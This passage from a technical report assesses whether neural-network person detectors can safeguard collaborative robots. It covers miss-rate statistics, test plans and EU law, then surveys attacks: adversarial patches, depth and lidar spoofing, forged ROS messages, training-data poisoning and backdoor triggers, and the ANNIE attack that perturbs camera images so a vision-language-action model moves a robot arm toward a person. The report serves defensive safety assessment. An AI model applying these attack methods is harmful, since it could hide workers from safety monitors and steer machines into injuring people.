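PFH covers component failures, but not a detector that works as designed and still overlooks someone. When the UR3's network misses a head under a white helmet, every component is working, so a watchdog would keep receiving its signal. A second computer running the same network on the same image would also miss the head.

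ISO 13849 deals with design errors separately, through rules for how a builder specifies, writes and tests software. The rules suit programs whose correct behaviour someone can write down in advance, such as stopping the robot whenever a light curtain's beam is interrupted. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a head, so developers train a network to recognise one.

Carmakers have a standard for this second kind of failure, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from sensors and software that have no fault but perform poorly in some situations. For machines, the nearest equivalent is IEC 62998, the sensor standard that Sonair used to work out its detection tests.

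A builder still needs some way to decide how often a detector can acceptably miss people. The PFH limits are the obvious choice, although ISO did not set them for this purpose.

### From missed frames to missed people

Suppose people enter the stop zone ten times an hour and the detector misses each of them in 8.5 percent of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in n consecutive frames would be 0.085ⁿ. Six misses in a row would happen 3.8 times per million hours, which is too often even for PL c. Seven in a row would happen 0.32 times per million hours, which is within the limit for PL d.

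The robot would therefore have to stop in time even if it detected a person seven frames late. At 30 frames per second, seven frames take 233 ms, during which a person walks 373 mm. Adding this to the UR3's 800 mm gives 1,173 mm, before the other corrections. At 13 frames per second, the speed the tracker reached on recorded video, seven frames take 538 ms and add 862 mm.

However, real misses probably come in runs. Suppose that after one miss, the chance of another is 80 percent. This value is made up, but a white helmet caused misses in about 70 percent of frames in normal and bright light. The chance of missing a person seven times in a row from the moment they enter is then

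0.085 × 0.8⁶ = 0.022

or about one person every four and a half hours. To get below one in a million per hour, the separation distance would have to allow for 63 missed frames. These take 2.1 seconds, during which a person walks 3.4 m. Few factories could spare that much room around a small arm.

A detector may miss some people for the entire time they are near the robot. Missing one entrant in a thousand would be an excellent result in most published comparisons, but at ten entries an hour it means 0.01 misses per hour, ten thousand times the PL d limit. Extra distance doesn't help these people because the robot never reacts to them.

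The comparison with PFH somewhat overstates the detector's relative risk, because a broken camera endangers everyone who enters until somebody notices the fault, while a missed detection endangers one person once. If a fault went unnoticed for an eight-hour shift, 80 people would enter unprotected. At the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, that would mean an average of 80 unprotected entries per million hours. The detector that misses one person in a thousand would cause 10,000 in the same time, which is still 125 times as many.

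Most people the system fails to detect would escape injury, since the arm may be on the other side of the table or they may step back. But the builder has already used exposure and the chance of avoiding harm to choose the Performance Level, so using them again to justify missed detections would count them twice.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose n people walk into the zone, one after another, and the detector finds them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

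p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Entries without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | At ten entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | One miss every 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One miss every 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | One miss every 1,000 hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | One miss every million hours |

A flawless test with 3,000 entries is thus compatible with the rate of one in a hundred per hour. Showing that the detector meets the PL d limit would take 30 million entries without a miss. That test would last over 28 years with one person walking in every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day of the year. If the detector misses one person in n entries, the highest plausible miss rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

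The UR3 tests included 80 timed stops. Even if the robot stopped every time, this would only show that it fails in fewer than about 4 percent of cases. Timing began when the vision system reported a person, so the results couldn't include people it missed.

The rule also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues counted misses in 900 frames, but those frames cover half a minute of video, which contains perhaps a few dozen entries by a person. Only the entries could count as separate trials. If one person walks in 3,000 times in the same overalls, the results are good evidence for that person in those overalls, but not for other people or clothing. Developers can run millions of tests with simulated people, but the resulting miss rate may not hold for real people.

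### A test plan

A builder can't afford enough trials to demonstrate a miss rate of one in ten million, but can search for the conditions in which the detector fails, which takes far fewer. If a detector misses one in ten people wearing hoods, 30 test entries by people in hoods have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one miss.

| Vary | Include |
|---|---|
| Posture | Walking, crouching, leaning over the table, lying on the floor, standing still for several minutes |
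| Clothing | Bare heads, helmets, hoods, visors, the darkest and shiniest work clothes on site |
| Light | Lamps off, normal working light, the strongest sun the cell will get, a lamp that flickers |
| Occlusion | A person partly behind the arm, a workpiece, a trolley or a colleague |
| People | Different heights, builds, hair and skin colours, and anyone who uses a wheelchair or walking aid |

Five postures, four kinds of clothing, three levels of light and three degrees of occlusion make 180 test combinations. Showing that the miss rate is no more than 1 percent in each combination takes 300 entries without a miss. That makes 54,000 entries in total, or 150 hours at one entry every ten seconds. A small company can start with the combinations that seem hardest for the detector, and correct or abandon the detector if it fails there.

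The arm can stand still during this test while the computer records when the monitor would have stopped it, so nobody has to walk up to a moving robot. But the arm has to be in the camera's view in its various working positions, because it hides people. Each time a person enters, the testers should note the longest run of missed frames and whether the stop signal came before the person crossed the line. The builder can use the longest run to work out how much distance has to be added.

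Next, testers cause faults on purpose. They unplug the camera, cover the lens, tilt the bracket, shut down the detection program, pull out the network cable, and load the computer with other work until images arrive late. After each fault, the robot should stop within the time the separation distance allows. For Category 3, testers also disable one channel at a time and check that the other still stops the robot.

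A frozen picture is one of the hardest faults to catch because the detector keeps receiving a sharp image of an empty cell and all the programs keep running. A time stamp on each frame helps if the camera itself creates it. A small blinking light in the camera's view is a cruder method, but it tests the whole path from the lens to the software.

After that, the team measures complete stops with the robot moving, using a dummy or another test object in place of a person. The separation distance should include a margin beyond the slowest stop measured. After 80 stops under the same conditions, the chance that the next one will be slower than all of them is 1 in 81. At ten stops an hour, a stop slower than any in the test would occur about once a shift.

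These results apply only to the system the team tested. Retraining the network can change its response to any picture, so an update that helps it detect people in helmets may make it worse at detecting people in hoods. The team should keep recordings of all test entries, run every new version on them, and then repeat some of the live tests. A moved lamp, new uniforms, a larger workpiece or an update to the robot's software can also make new tests necessary. Brakes wear, so the team should repeat the stopping tests at intervals even if nobody has changed anything.

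### The standards at the end of 2026

ISO 10218:2025 covers the safety functions that a robot and its cell need. The previous edition required PL d with Category 3 unless a risk assessment justified a different level, as the UR3 team's did. The new edition specifies the required reliability for each function. It still leaves requirements for how well a sensor detects people largely to the sensor standards.

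The most important of these is IEC 61496, which divides protective sensors into types. Type 2 can serve up to PL c and Type 3 up to PL d. Two parts of the standard cover vision-based devices. Part 4-2 covers cameras that view a known pattern and trigger the stop when anything hides some of it, and part 4-3 covers stereo cameras that measure depth. Both parts describe presence-based detection, so a neural network that detects heads fits neither. Both are technical specifications, which IEC publishes when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard.

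ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI systems, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II also needs additional measures, and no known measures are enough for Class III. A neural network trained to detect people most likely belongs in Class II, and the additional measures would include extensive testing and a separate monitor that doesn't rely on the network. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements.

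### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. Products already on the market under the Directive can stay on sale, and existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire. ISO 10218:2025 was listed under the Directive in September 2026, so a builder should check that it is also listed under the Regulation before relying on it for a new cell.

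The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in a laboratory. A cell like the one in the UR3 experiment could qualify, but a copy of it in a factory would not.

Several of its requirements apply directly to camera systems. A fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A camera monitor whose computer can crash without stopping the robot does not meet these requirements. The robot may restart by itself in automatic mode if this creates no hazard. Manufacturers must also enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable, and supply any special equipment and instructions for doing so. The Regulation adds duties to protect safety software against tampering.

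The Regulation sets further requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on the safety decisions its software makes, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The records are meant to prove conformity to the authorities, but they might also help explain why a system failed to detect someone.

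The rules on who checks a system depend on the same phrase. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| System | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, sold separately | Notified body |
| Machine with such a system built in | Notified body, for that system only |
| Other device for detecting people, sold separately | Manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
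| Robot cell whose builder has added a detector that is not self-evolving | Apparently the manufacturer alone |

The last row is an inference. The Regulation defines a safety component as something its maker places on the market independently, and its list of machines that need special procedures doesn't include robot cells.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and nearly all person detectors stop learning before installation. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, acknowledges that most models have fixed parameters once in use, but argues that the law applies based on what a system is capable of, so a model trained beforehand to adapt its behaviour would count as self-evolving. The company's post *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* applies this to models with fixed parameters that respond flexibly to new inputs.

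That reading is possible, but it stretches the word "evolving". A frozen network always gives the same output for the same picture, and any sensor responds differently to different pictures. Intertek also sells assessments, so it would gain from a broad reading. Only the European Commission or the courts could give an official answer. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission has released draft chapters of its guide to the Regulation, and their content may still change.

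The dispute makes little practical difference for a camera sold as a separate product. No harmonised standard covers a learned detector, so the manufacturer would need a notified body either way. The dispute matters much more to a company that trains its own detector and builds it into a cell, because under the narrow reading the company could assess its own work.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now adds few requirements for machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended it in July 2026, moving machinery to a group of products that only a few of the Act's articles cover. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

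The AI Act's requirements will reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI systems. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover areas including risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the same date for AI safety components in products that remain directly under the Act, such as lifts and toys. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

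For a period that may last 18 months, from January 2027 until the new AI requirements apply, builders have only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. Even after that, the new requirements may not cover some learned detectors. Under the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product must be assessed by a third party. If a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, a company that builds one into its own robot cell may not have to use a notified body or, from 2028, meet the new AI requirements. The Commission could close this gap in its guide or by changing the list of machines that need special procedures.

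Changes after installation can also bring new duties. The European Union considers a modification substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain further protection, such as a safeguard that requires changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The definition includes digital changes, so a factory that retrains a purchased detector on its own pictures could become the manufacturer of the retrained detector. Manufacturers must also ensure that the machine logs each version of its safety software and keeps the record for five years after the upload.

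### The argument over certifying learned detectors

The main argument for certifying learned detectors is that they can avoid needless stops and let the robot work closer to people. Conventional sensors also miss people, and their probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) doesn't include those misses either. If certification is refused, the same detectors might still be used as advisory systems, with staff treating them as the safeguard and no outside body checking them.

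A neural network is predictable enough to assess. Once its parameters are fixed, a developer can replay any recorded entry and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences, which makes the network easier to test than many mechanical parts.

The case against certification is that a neural network's test results can't be assumed to hold in untested conditions. A light curtain with a resolution of 30 mm detects any opaque object at least that thick, because the object has to block a beam. Testing it with a 30 mm rod at the worst positions therefore also shows that it will detect arms and legs. But a neural network that detects a crouching person in a helmet may miss someone standing upright in a hood, although the second person is larger and easier to see. Each new condition needs its own trials, and nobody can list all the conditions in advance.

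Where the state of the art can't meet a requirement, the European Union requires only that the machine come as close as possible to the objective. A manufacturer who argues that no detector finds everyone would still find it hard to claim that an 8.5 percent miss rate is unavoidable, because certified presence-based sensors are also part of the state of the art.

Combining a learned detector with a presence-based sensor may reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000, the sensor misses one in 10,000, and either can stop the robot. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in ten million entries. At ten entries an hour, that rate is the PL d limit. Demonstrating the two rates separately takes about 3,000 and 30,000 entries without a miss, which is a few weeks' work instead of 28 years.

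This reduction in testing depends on the two devices failing independently, which is difficult to prove. A person crouching behind a cabinet may be hidden from both. If the sensor also fails in just one in a hundred of the cases the network misses, the combined failure rate is a hundred times too high. Testers would have to collect the cases in which one device fails and check the other on those. To show that the sensor fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of the cases the network misses, they would need 30,000 such cases.

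On present evidence, a certifier could reasonably approve a learned detector that can only make the robot more cautious, with a presence-based sensor as the safeguard. Approving a learned detector as the only safeguard at PL d would require a miss rate that no one can yet demonstrate.

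## Assessing attacks that hide a person from the monitor

Miss rates measured in tests apply to people who aren't trying to deceive the detector. If someone is, a detector that found everyone in 3,000 trial entries may still miss that person every time.

### Who might interfere, and why

| Person | Possible motive | Likely means |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Avoiding stops to finish sooner | Covering a sensor, approaching through a blind spot |
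| Insider with a grievance | Harming the company or a colleague | Moving a camera, changing the zones |
| Visitor | A prank, theft or sabotage | Unusual clothing, a bright light |
| Remote intruder | Extortion or sabotage | Altering messages or settings over the network |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | Sabotage | Altering the training data, the model or an update |

The worker is probably the most common of these and usually means no harm. The operator who died in 1984 got past an interlocked gate, perhaps only to clear scrap off the floor.

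Clothing printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from a camera can help a burglar avoid detection, but near a robot it endangers the wearer. To hurt someone else this way, an attacker would have to get the pattern onto the victim's work clothes or helmet. Changing the zone settings or the camera would be simpler and would affect everyone in the cell.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, distinguishes attackers who have the full model and its training data from those who can only observe its outputs. An attacker can prepare an attack on one model and hope that it transfers to another. An insider might copy the cell's detector, but a visitor would have to rely on transfer unless the cell's builder used a detector that anyone can download.

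### Four points of entry

Attackers can interfere with the scene, the sensor, the network and its settings, or the model.

A person can change the scene without access to the equipment, for example by wearing a printed pattern or clothes the detector handles badly, or by hiding behind a trolley. Attacking the sensor means changing how light reaches it, for example by aiming a lamp at the lens or damaging its cover.

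Data from the sensor pass through software and cables. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) covers an attack on software that uses pictures and depth readings to check whether a user is at a certain place. The attack replaces the depth readings and leaves the colour picture unchanged. Because this happens after the readings leave the sensor, a tamper-resistant sensor alone can't prevent it. The UR3 cell also combines colour and depth. If someone replaced its depth readings, the network would still find every head, but the software could place the person too far away and let the robot run.

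The UR3's vision system reports people's positions to the robot controller through ROS. The original version of ROS doesn't check who sent a message, so in a cell that uses it, an intruder on the network could report that the room is empty. Changing a zone setting from 800 mm to 80 mm would be even simpler, and would remove the protection for everyone even though the detector would still pass its tests.

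Attacks on the model happen before the cell goes into service. In a poisoning attack, someone adds misleading examples to the training data. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a particular sticker, is in the picture, and behave normally otherwise. Test entries won't reveal a backdoor unless one includes the trigger. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, note that limited access to training data often makes such attacks impractical. That is less reassuring for a builder who downloads the training pictures or buys a finished model, because other people have already had access to the data.

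### How a printed pattern hides a person

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model give a wrong output when the pattern is in view. To hide someone, the patch must lower their confidence score below the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 and a patch lowers the score of a person in plain view from 0.9 to 0.3, the detector reports nobody there.

Researchers compute a patch by placing it on many photographs of people and adjusting its colours step by step to lower the detector's scores. They also vary its size, angle and brightness so that it is more likely to work when printed and filmed.

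Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were, to their knowledge, the first to use a patch to hide people from a detector. Earlier work had concentrated on objects that always look much the same, such as stop signs. Their patch measured about 40 cm by 40 cm and targeted YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. In a set of test photographs, they counted only people whom YOLOv2 had found without a patch, so recall started at 100 percent. The best patch reduced it to 26 percent. A patch of random noise reduced it only to 87 percent, so most of the effect came from the pattern and not from covering part of the body.

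The team added these patches to the photographs digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and concluded that it worked "quite well", but they didn't count successes. Holding the patch in the right position seemed to matter, and the patch didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

Within a week, a website was selling T-shirts with the pattern (Peng, 2019). Peng also quotes Google researcher David Ha, who predicted that the shirts would be useless against anything but variants of YOLOv2. A visitor might wear one without thinking of the robot.

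### Patches that work on several detectors

Later patches transfer better than Ha expected. Yan, Hu and colleagues (April 2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a new method on Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9. Their patches lower the detector's scores, displace its boxes and disrupt the step that removes duplicates. Earlier patches often attacked only the scores, which let the other parts of the detector compensate.

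They measured average precision, which combines recall and precision over all thresholds, and set it to 100 for pictures without a patch. On the same photographs that Thys and colleagues used, patches computed for the detector under attack reduced the score to between 0.89 and 28.40. Patches computed for one detector and used on another left it below 45 in every case. Faster R-CNN was the hardest to fool, with scores from 28 to 44. (The labels in the paper's table and its text disagree about which detector was the target. These figures follow the text.)

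Yan and colleagues then had volunteers wear a 24 cm by 24 cm printed patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials in each of the nine positions. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m and when the person faced the camera. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would only show, at 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate is above 86 percent, though a rate that high would be more than enough for an attacker.

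Results also vary a great deal between laboratories. When Yan and colleagues ran the 2019 method against YOLOv2, the score fell to 5.66. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports 24.97 for the same method and detector. Its own patches, computed for YOLOv2, left Faster R-CNN at about 70, while Yan and colleagues report 44 for theirs. The new method and differences in the test set-up may each explain part of that gap.

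### Distance and angle

The 2025 team also criticised its field for publishing isolated successes and ran more controlled tests. It put life-size cardboard figures of celebrities in a laboratory with fixed lighting and showed the patches on a screen in front of them. The camera was 2 to 9 m away, up to 45 degrees to the side and up to 20 degrees above or below. The patches generally worked less well at greater distances, but the results were erratic, with large jumps. A patch sometimes still worked at the most extreme angles. With real people moving about, the patches worked only part of the time.

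*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a similar decline in effectiveness with distance for 30 types of patch photographed in different light. The detector's average precision recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew to 9 m.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured most closely how an attack's success depends on the view. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures of each. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the object a particular wrong label.

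| Distance | Up to 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | No result |

Close up, the patch hardly ever worked from a steep angle, but at 1 to 3 m it worked best from a steep angle. Yuan and Zhang's tests didn't involve people, so the percentages don't carry over to a person detector. But the tests show that a builder can't assume a patch will fail just because the camera views it from the side.

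They also checked the common shortcut of adding the patch to a picture digitally. At steep angles and distances under 1 m, this method predicted a 60 percent success rate, but the printed patches achieved 0.2 percent. The large reductions that Thys and Yan report for their test photographs also come from digital patches, so printed ones may do considerably worse.

### Infrared cameras

Thermal cameras detect body heat, not printed colours, but attackers can change the pattern of heat instead. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier attacks that used a board of small light bulbs, specially patterned clothing, or warming and cooling pastes worn on the body. In the paper's own tests, simulating the pastes on thermal images lowered a detector's average precision from 0.92 to 0.36.

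Part of that drop came from covering the body, since random noise alone reduced the score to 0.64. The simulation is also a best case for the attacker, because lighting, posture and materials make real attacks less successful. Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patches are weaker than previously believed, at least against a detector trained to expect them.

The thermal sensor that Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed for telling people from vehicles would be much easier to fool. Someone might hide from it just by covering their skin.

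A single pattern can also affect two kinds of camera. *CDUPatch* (2025) presents a coloured patch designed to mislead detectors that use visible and infrared images together, and shows it working on a car outdoors. Adding a thermal camera therefore doesn't automatically protect against patches, though the result for a car may not apply to a warm, moving person.

### Interference with depth cameras

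Bright light can make a stereo camera match the wrong points in its two pictures. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two light sources at two commercial stereo cameras and a drone. The cameras registered obstacles that weren't there, at apparent distances of 0.5 to 16 m. The attack worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m in daylight, without access to the cameras or knowledge of their software.

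Most of these false obstacles seemed nearer than the lights, and the drone stopped or drifted away. In a robot cell, the same effect would cause a needless stop. But one version made the light seem farther away than it was and masked the depth of a real obstacle. This version worked only when the glare was near the centre of the image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a drone flying into a tree. The same effect could hide a person at that spot in the image.

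Sensors that time reflected light have a different weakness: they can't always distinguish their own light from light sent by another source. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes an attack on lidar, the kind of laser sensor that factory scanners also use. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid laser pulses that mask the real echo, so the sensor loses a point from its data. Losing enough points could erase a pedestrian. IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors, includes tests with interfering light from sources such as ordinary and flashing lamps, but not from someone trying to defeat the sensor.

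Damage to the lens can also change measured distances. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested the effect of a small scratch on a camera's lens or protective cover. When a bright, compact light shone through the scratch, a streak appeared in the picture and shifted the apparent depth. Staff would struggle to tell such a scratch from normal wear. Cleaning a dusty cover with the wrong cloth could presumably cause a similar error by accident.

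### How far the results apply to a robot cell

A limited search of research papers found no test of an attack that hides a person from a certified safety camera or the monitor of a collaborative robot cell. Manufacturers and testing companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest result, *ANNIE* (2025), concerns attacks on the model that steers the robot. Any conclusion about a safety monitor therefore has to come from comparing the cell with the conditions researchers have tested.

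If the UR3's camera is directly above the base, the head of a 1.7 m person standing on the 800 mm line is about 1.9 m from the lens. That is slightly farther than in the tests by Yan and colleagues but within the range of several other studies. In *PapMOT* (2025), for example, patches worked at 0.8 to 4.1 m.

The angle differs much more. A patch 1.3 m up on the chest of someone facing the middle of the cell would be tilted about 70 degrees away from the camera and would appear only a third of its real height. If the person turned round, it would be out of sight. The tests with cardboard figures stopped at 20 degrees above or below, so they did not cover this view. A patch on top of a cap would be tilted only about 25 degrees, but it would have to fool a detector trained on heads seen from above. The patches for people in these studies targeted whole-body detectors, mostly from the front or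 side.

An attacker in the UR3 cell wouldn't need a patch. Laboratory tests by Duque Suárez and colleagues showed that a white helmet or plain paper on the head can be enough to hide a person from the detector in most frames. Anyone who watched the robot for a while might discover this by chance, with no knowledge of neural networks.

The depth readings and the tracker would not help, because Amaya-Mejía and colleagues use both only for heads the network has already found. *PapMOT* also shows that patches can disrupt tracking by adding false boxes. This matters less in the UR3 cell, where the robot responds to the nearest person, whoever that is, so extra boxes would mostly cause needless stops.

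A presence-based monitor is much harder to fool. A printed shirt doesn't change the shape of the body underneath, and a depth camera would still register an object 1.7 m tall where the floor should be empty. The certified products described earlier all appear to work this way, so the research on patches probably doesn't apply to them. They are vulnerable to missing and false readings caused by dark clothing, areas hidden from the camera and interfering light, which could remove a person from the data unless the monitor treats unseen space as occupied.

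Using several cameras also makes an attack harder. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists the obstacles a printed pattern has to overcome: loss of detail in printing, changes in light, bending of the body, movement, and cameras with different positions and settings. If any one camera can stop the robot, the pattern has to fool all of them at once. A patch on the chest is unlikely to do that, but a whole patterned garment might if every camera feeds the same network.

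Finally, coworkers can see a patch. Sharma and colleagues call this its only limitation, and consider it minor because people are seldom involved in AI-based systems. On a factory floor, other workers are often nearby, though they may not know that a strange pattern on a jacket can hide its wearer from the monitor.

### Why ordinary miss rates don't limit an attack

A detector's overall miss rate is an average over the conditions in which people enter:

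m = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …

where each p is the share of entries made under one condition and each m with a number is the miss rate under that condition. Testing estimates the average for normal work, but an attacker can choose the condition.

Suppose a detector misses everyone who wears a certain silver cape and finds everyone else. If one entry in 10,000 is by someone wearing that cape, the overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000, which would be excellent. A test with 3,000 entries in the usual mix of clothing has a 74 percent chance of including no cape and therefore recording no misses. But if an attacker gives the cape to a colleague, the miss rate for that colleague while wearing it is 100 percent.

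Extra distance to allow for missed frames gives little protection either. If a detector misses 8.5 percent of frames independently, seven misses in a row are extremely rare. But with the 2019 patch, YOLOv2 missed 74 percent of the people it would otherwise have found. At that rate, seven misses in a row would happen 12 percent of the time even if the frames were independent, which they aren't, because the person wears the same patch in every frame.

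The calculation that assumes the network and the sensor fail independently is also invalid for these attacks, because someone who knows the cell can both wear a patch and approach from behind a cabinet. The attacker is then a common cause of both failures.

An attacker can also choose the timing, waiting until the arm is swinging towards a colleague who has their back to it. A risk assessment that assumed the person could step aside would no longer be valid.

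The builder can also search for gaps deliberately. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes a simulated person who learns to provoke dangerous situations, for instance by reaching around a barrier, and tests the method on simulations of six industrial workplaces. Like an attacker, this kind of search is more likely to find a rare gap than repeating ordinary movements is, because it aims for dangerous situations, but it can't show that no gaps remain.

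Nobody has the data to estimate how many attacks occur per million hours, so a builder can't add them to the PFH. It makes more sense to compare attacks by what they require and what harm they could do. Changing an unprotected zone setting takes a few minutes and endangers everyone the zone protects, whereas a printed patch takes technical skill, hides only one person, and may fail when the wearer turns. Zone settings therefore deserve attention first, on the published evidence.

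### False stops and missed people

Most of the false obstacles that Zhou and colleagues created would stop a robot rather than hide a person. A false stop normally wastes only production time. If someone triggers a 10-second stop every minute, the cell loses a sixth of its output. If the monitor misses a person, the robot may injure them, and no amount of production makes up for that. An attack that hides a single person can therefore be more serious than one that causes a thousand false stops.

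A cautious monitor makes some attacks less dangerous by turning them into false stops. When laser pulses erase a person from the data, a system that treats missing readings as empty floor lets the robot run. Under Veo's rule for unseen space, the same attack stops the robot. But an attacker can then easily halt production by blinding one sensor.

Repeated false stops can become a safety problem if staff respond by shrinking the zones, excluding part of the picture from monitoring or switching the monitor off. They may do this because the monitor seems faulty and orders are late. The robot may then fail to stop for anyone, including people not involved in the attack. A saboteur could cause false stops for this purpose, but a badly placed lamp could have the same effect. Staff should therefore investigate a sudden rise in unexplained stops before anyone changes the settings.

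## Assessing attacks on the robot's own vision

An attacker who can't hide a person from the safety monitor might try to mislead the robot instead. This is possible only if the robot uses a camera to decide where to move.

### A path that depends on the picture

The UR3 in Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' cell repeats a programmed routine, so a printed pattern on its table wouldn't change the arm's path. A robot steered by a vision-language-action (VLA) model has no stored path. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to cut an apple, and outputs the next small movement. That output can be as simple as four numbers, three for how far the gripper should move in each direction and one for whether it should be open or closed. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

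Errors can build up in this loop, because a wrong movement changes the next picture. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a single perception failure can cascade through a long series of movements.

With a VLA model, the builder also can't know the arm's path in advance, so the separation zone has to cover everything within the arm's reach.

### What ANNIE counts as a violation

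*ANNIE*, released in September 2025, measures whether an attack makes the robot do something unsafe, whereas most research on attacking these models measures whether the robot fails at its task. The team built nine simulated scenarios of an arm working at a table and generated 2,400 sequences of images and movements from them. They defined three classes of safety violation, which they say come from ISO/TS 15066.

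| Class | Violation | Example task | Attack success given in the text | Average of the published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The gripper comes too close to a person while the robot uses a dangerous tool | Cutting an apple with a knife | 52% | 72% |
| Dangerous | The gripper or an object moves too fast, or the gripper opens too early | Placing a cup on a plate | 67% | 52% |
| Risky | The robot touches something it shouldn't | Putting a sponge in the sink | 50% | 50% |

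Each class contains three tasks, and the team attacked two models, ACT and Baku, 20 times on each task. The last column averages the results in the paper's table, which don't match the figures in its text. The first two classes may be swapped in the text, but that wouldn't explain the difference between 67 and 72 percent. On either set of figures, at least half of the attacks succeeded in every class. Success rates varied far more between individual tasks, from 15 percent for placing a cup on a plate to 100 percent for opening a box with scissors.

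ANNIE's definitions follow the standard only loosely. Its critical class refers to the safety-rated monitored stop, under which any movement while a person is in the space would be a violation, however far away the tool is. But ANNIE lets the robot move if it keeps a fixed minimum distance. That is more like speed and separation monitoring (SSM), although the required distance in SSM depends on speed and stopping time. SSM also measures from the nearest moving part, which may be the robot's elbow or the tip of the knife, whereas ANNIE measures from the end of the arm.

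The dangerous class refers to SSM, but its speed limit does not depend on distance. This makes the limit more like power and force limiting (PFL), though the team did not measure force or pressure.

The risky class is defined on the assumption that nobody is near the robot. It covers damage to equipment and surroundings, so its 50 percent figure does not directly measure danger to people.

The paper gives no values for its distance and speed limits, so readers can't check whether a given violation would also break the standard. The standard also requires more than that the robot's controller operate safely. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 greatly expands the requirements for functional safety, meaning protection that depends on a control system working correctly. ANNIE describes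 no safety monitor in any of its scenarios, so its results show what the model would do if nothing else intervened.

### What ANNIE's attacker needs

The attacker in *ANNIE* changes the images on their way from the camera to the model. The team says this could happen inside a camera whose maker has built in a hidden fault, in the robot's memory, or on the network if a cloud server runs the model.

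For each image, a second neural network, called the attack leader, chooses the direction and size of a push, for example towards the person. The software adds this push to the movement the model was going to make to get a target, then makes small changes to the pixels, step by step, to bring the model's output closer to that target. The choice of direction affected the success rate in one comparison, where random pushes succeeded 10 percent of the time, pushes in a fixed direction towards the person 30 percent, and the attack leader's pushes 50 percent.

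To calculate the pixel changes, the attacker needs full details of the model. When the team calculated them on a substitute model and used them against ACT, success fell from 50 to 10 percent. The attacker also needs an attack leader trained for the task, because the leader performs poorly on tasks it wasn't trained on. However, in one scenario, changing about one image in three still succeeded every time, so the attacker doesn't need constant access.

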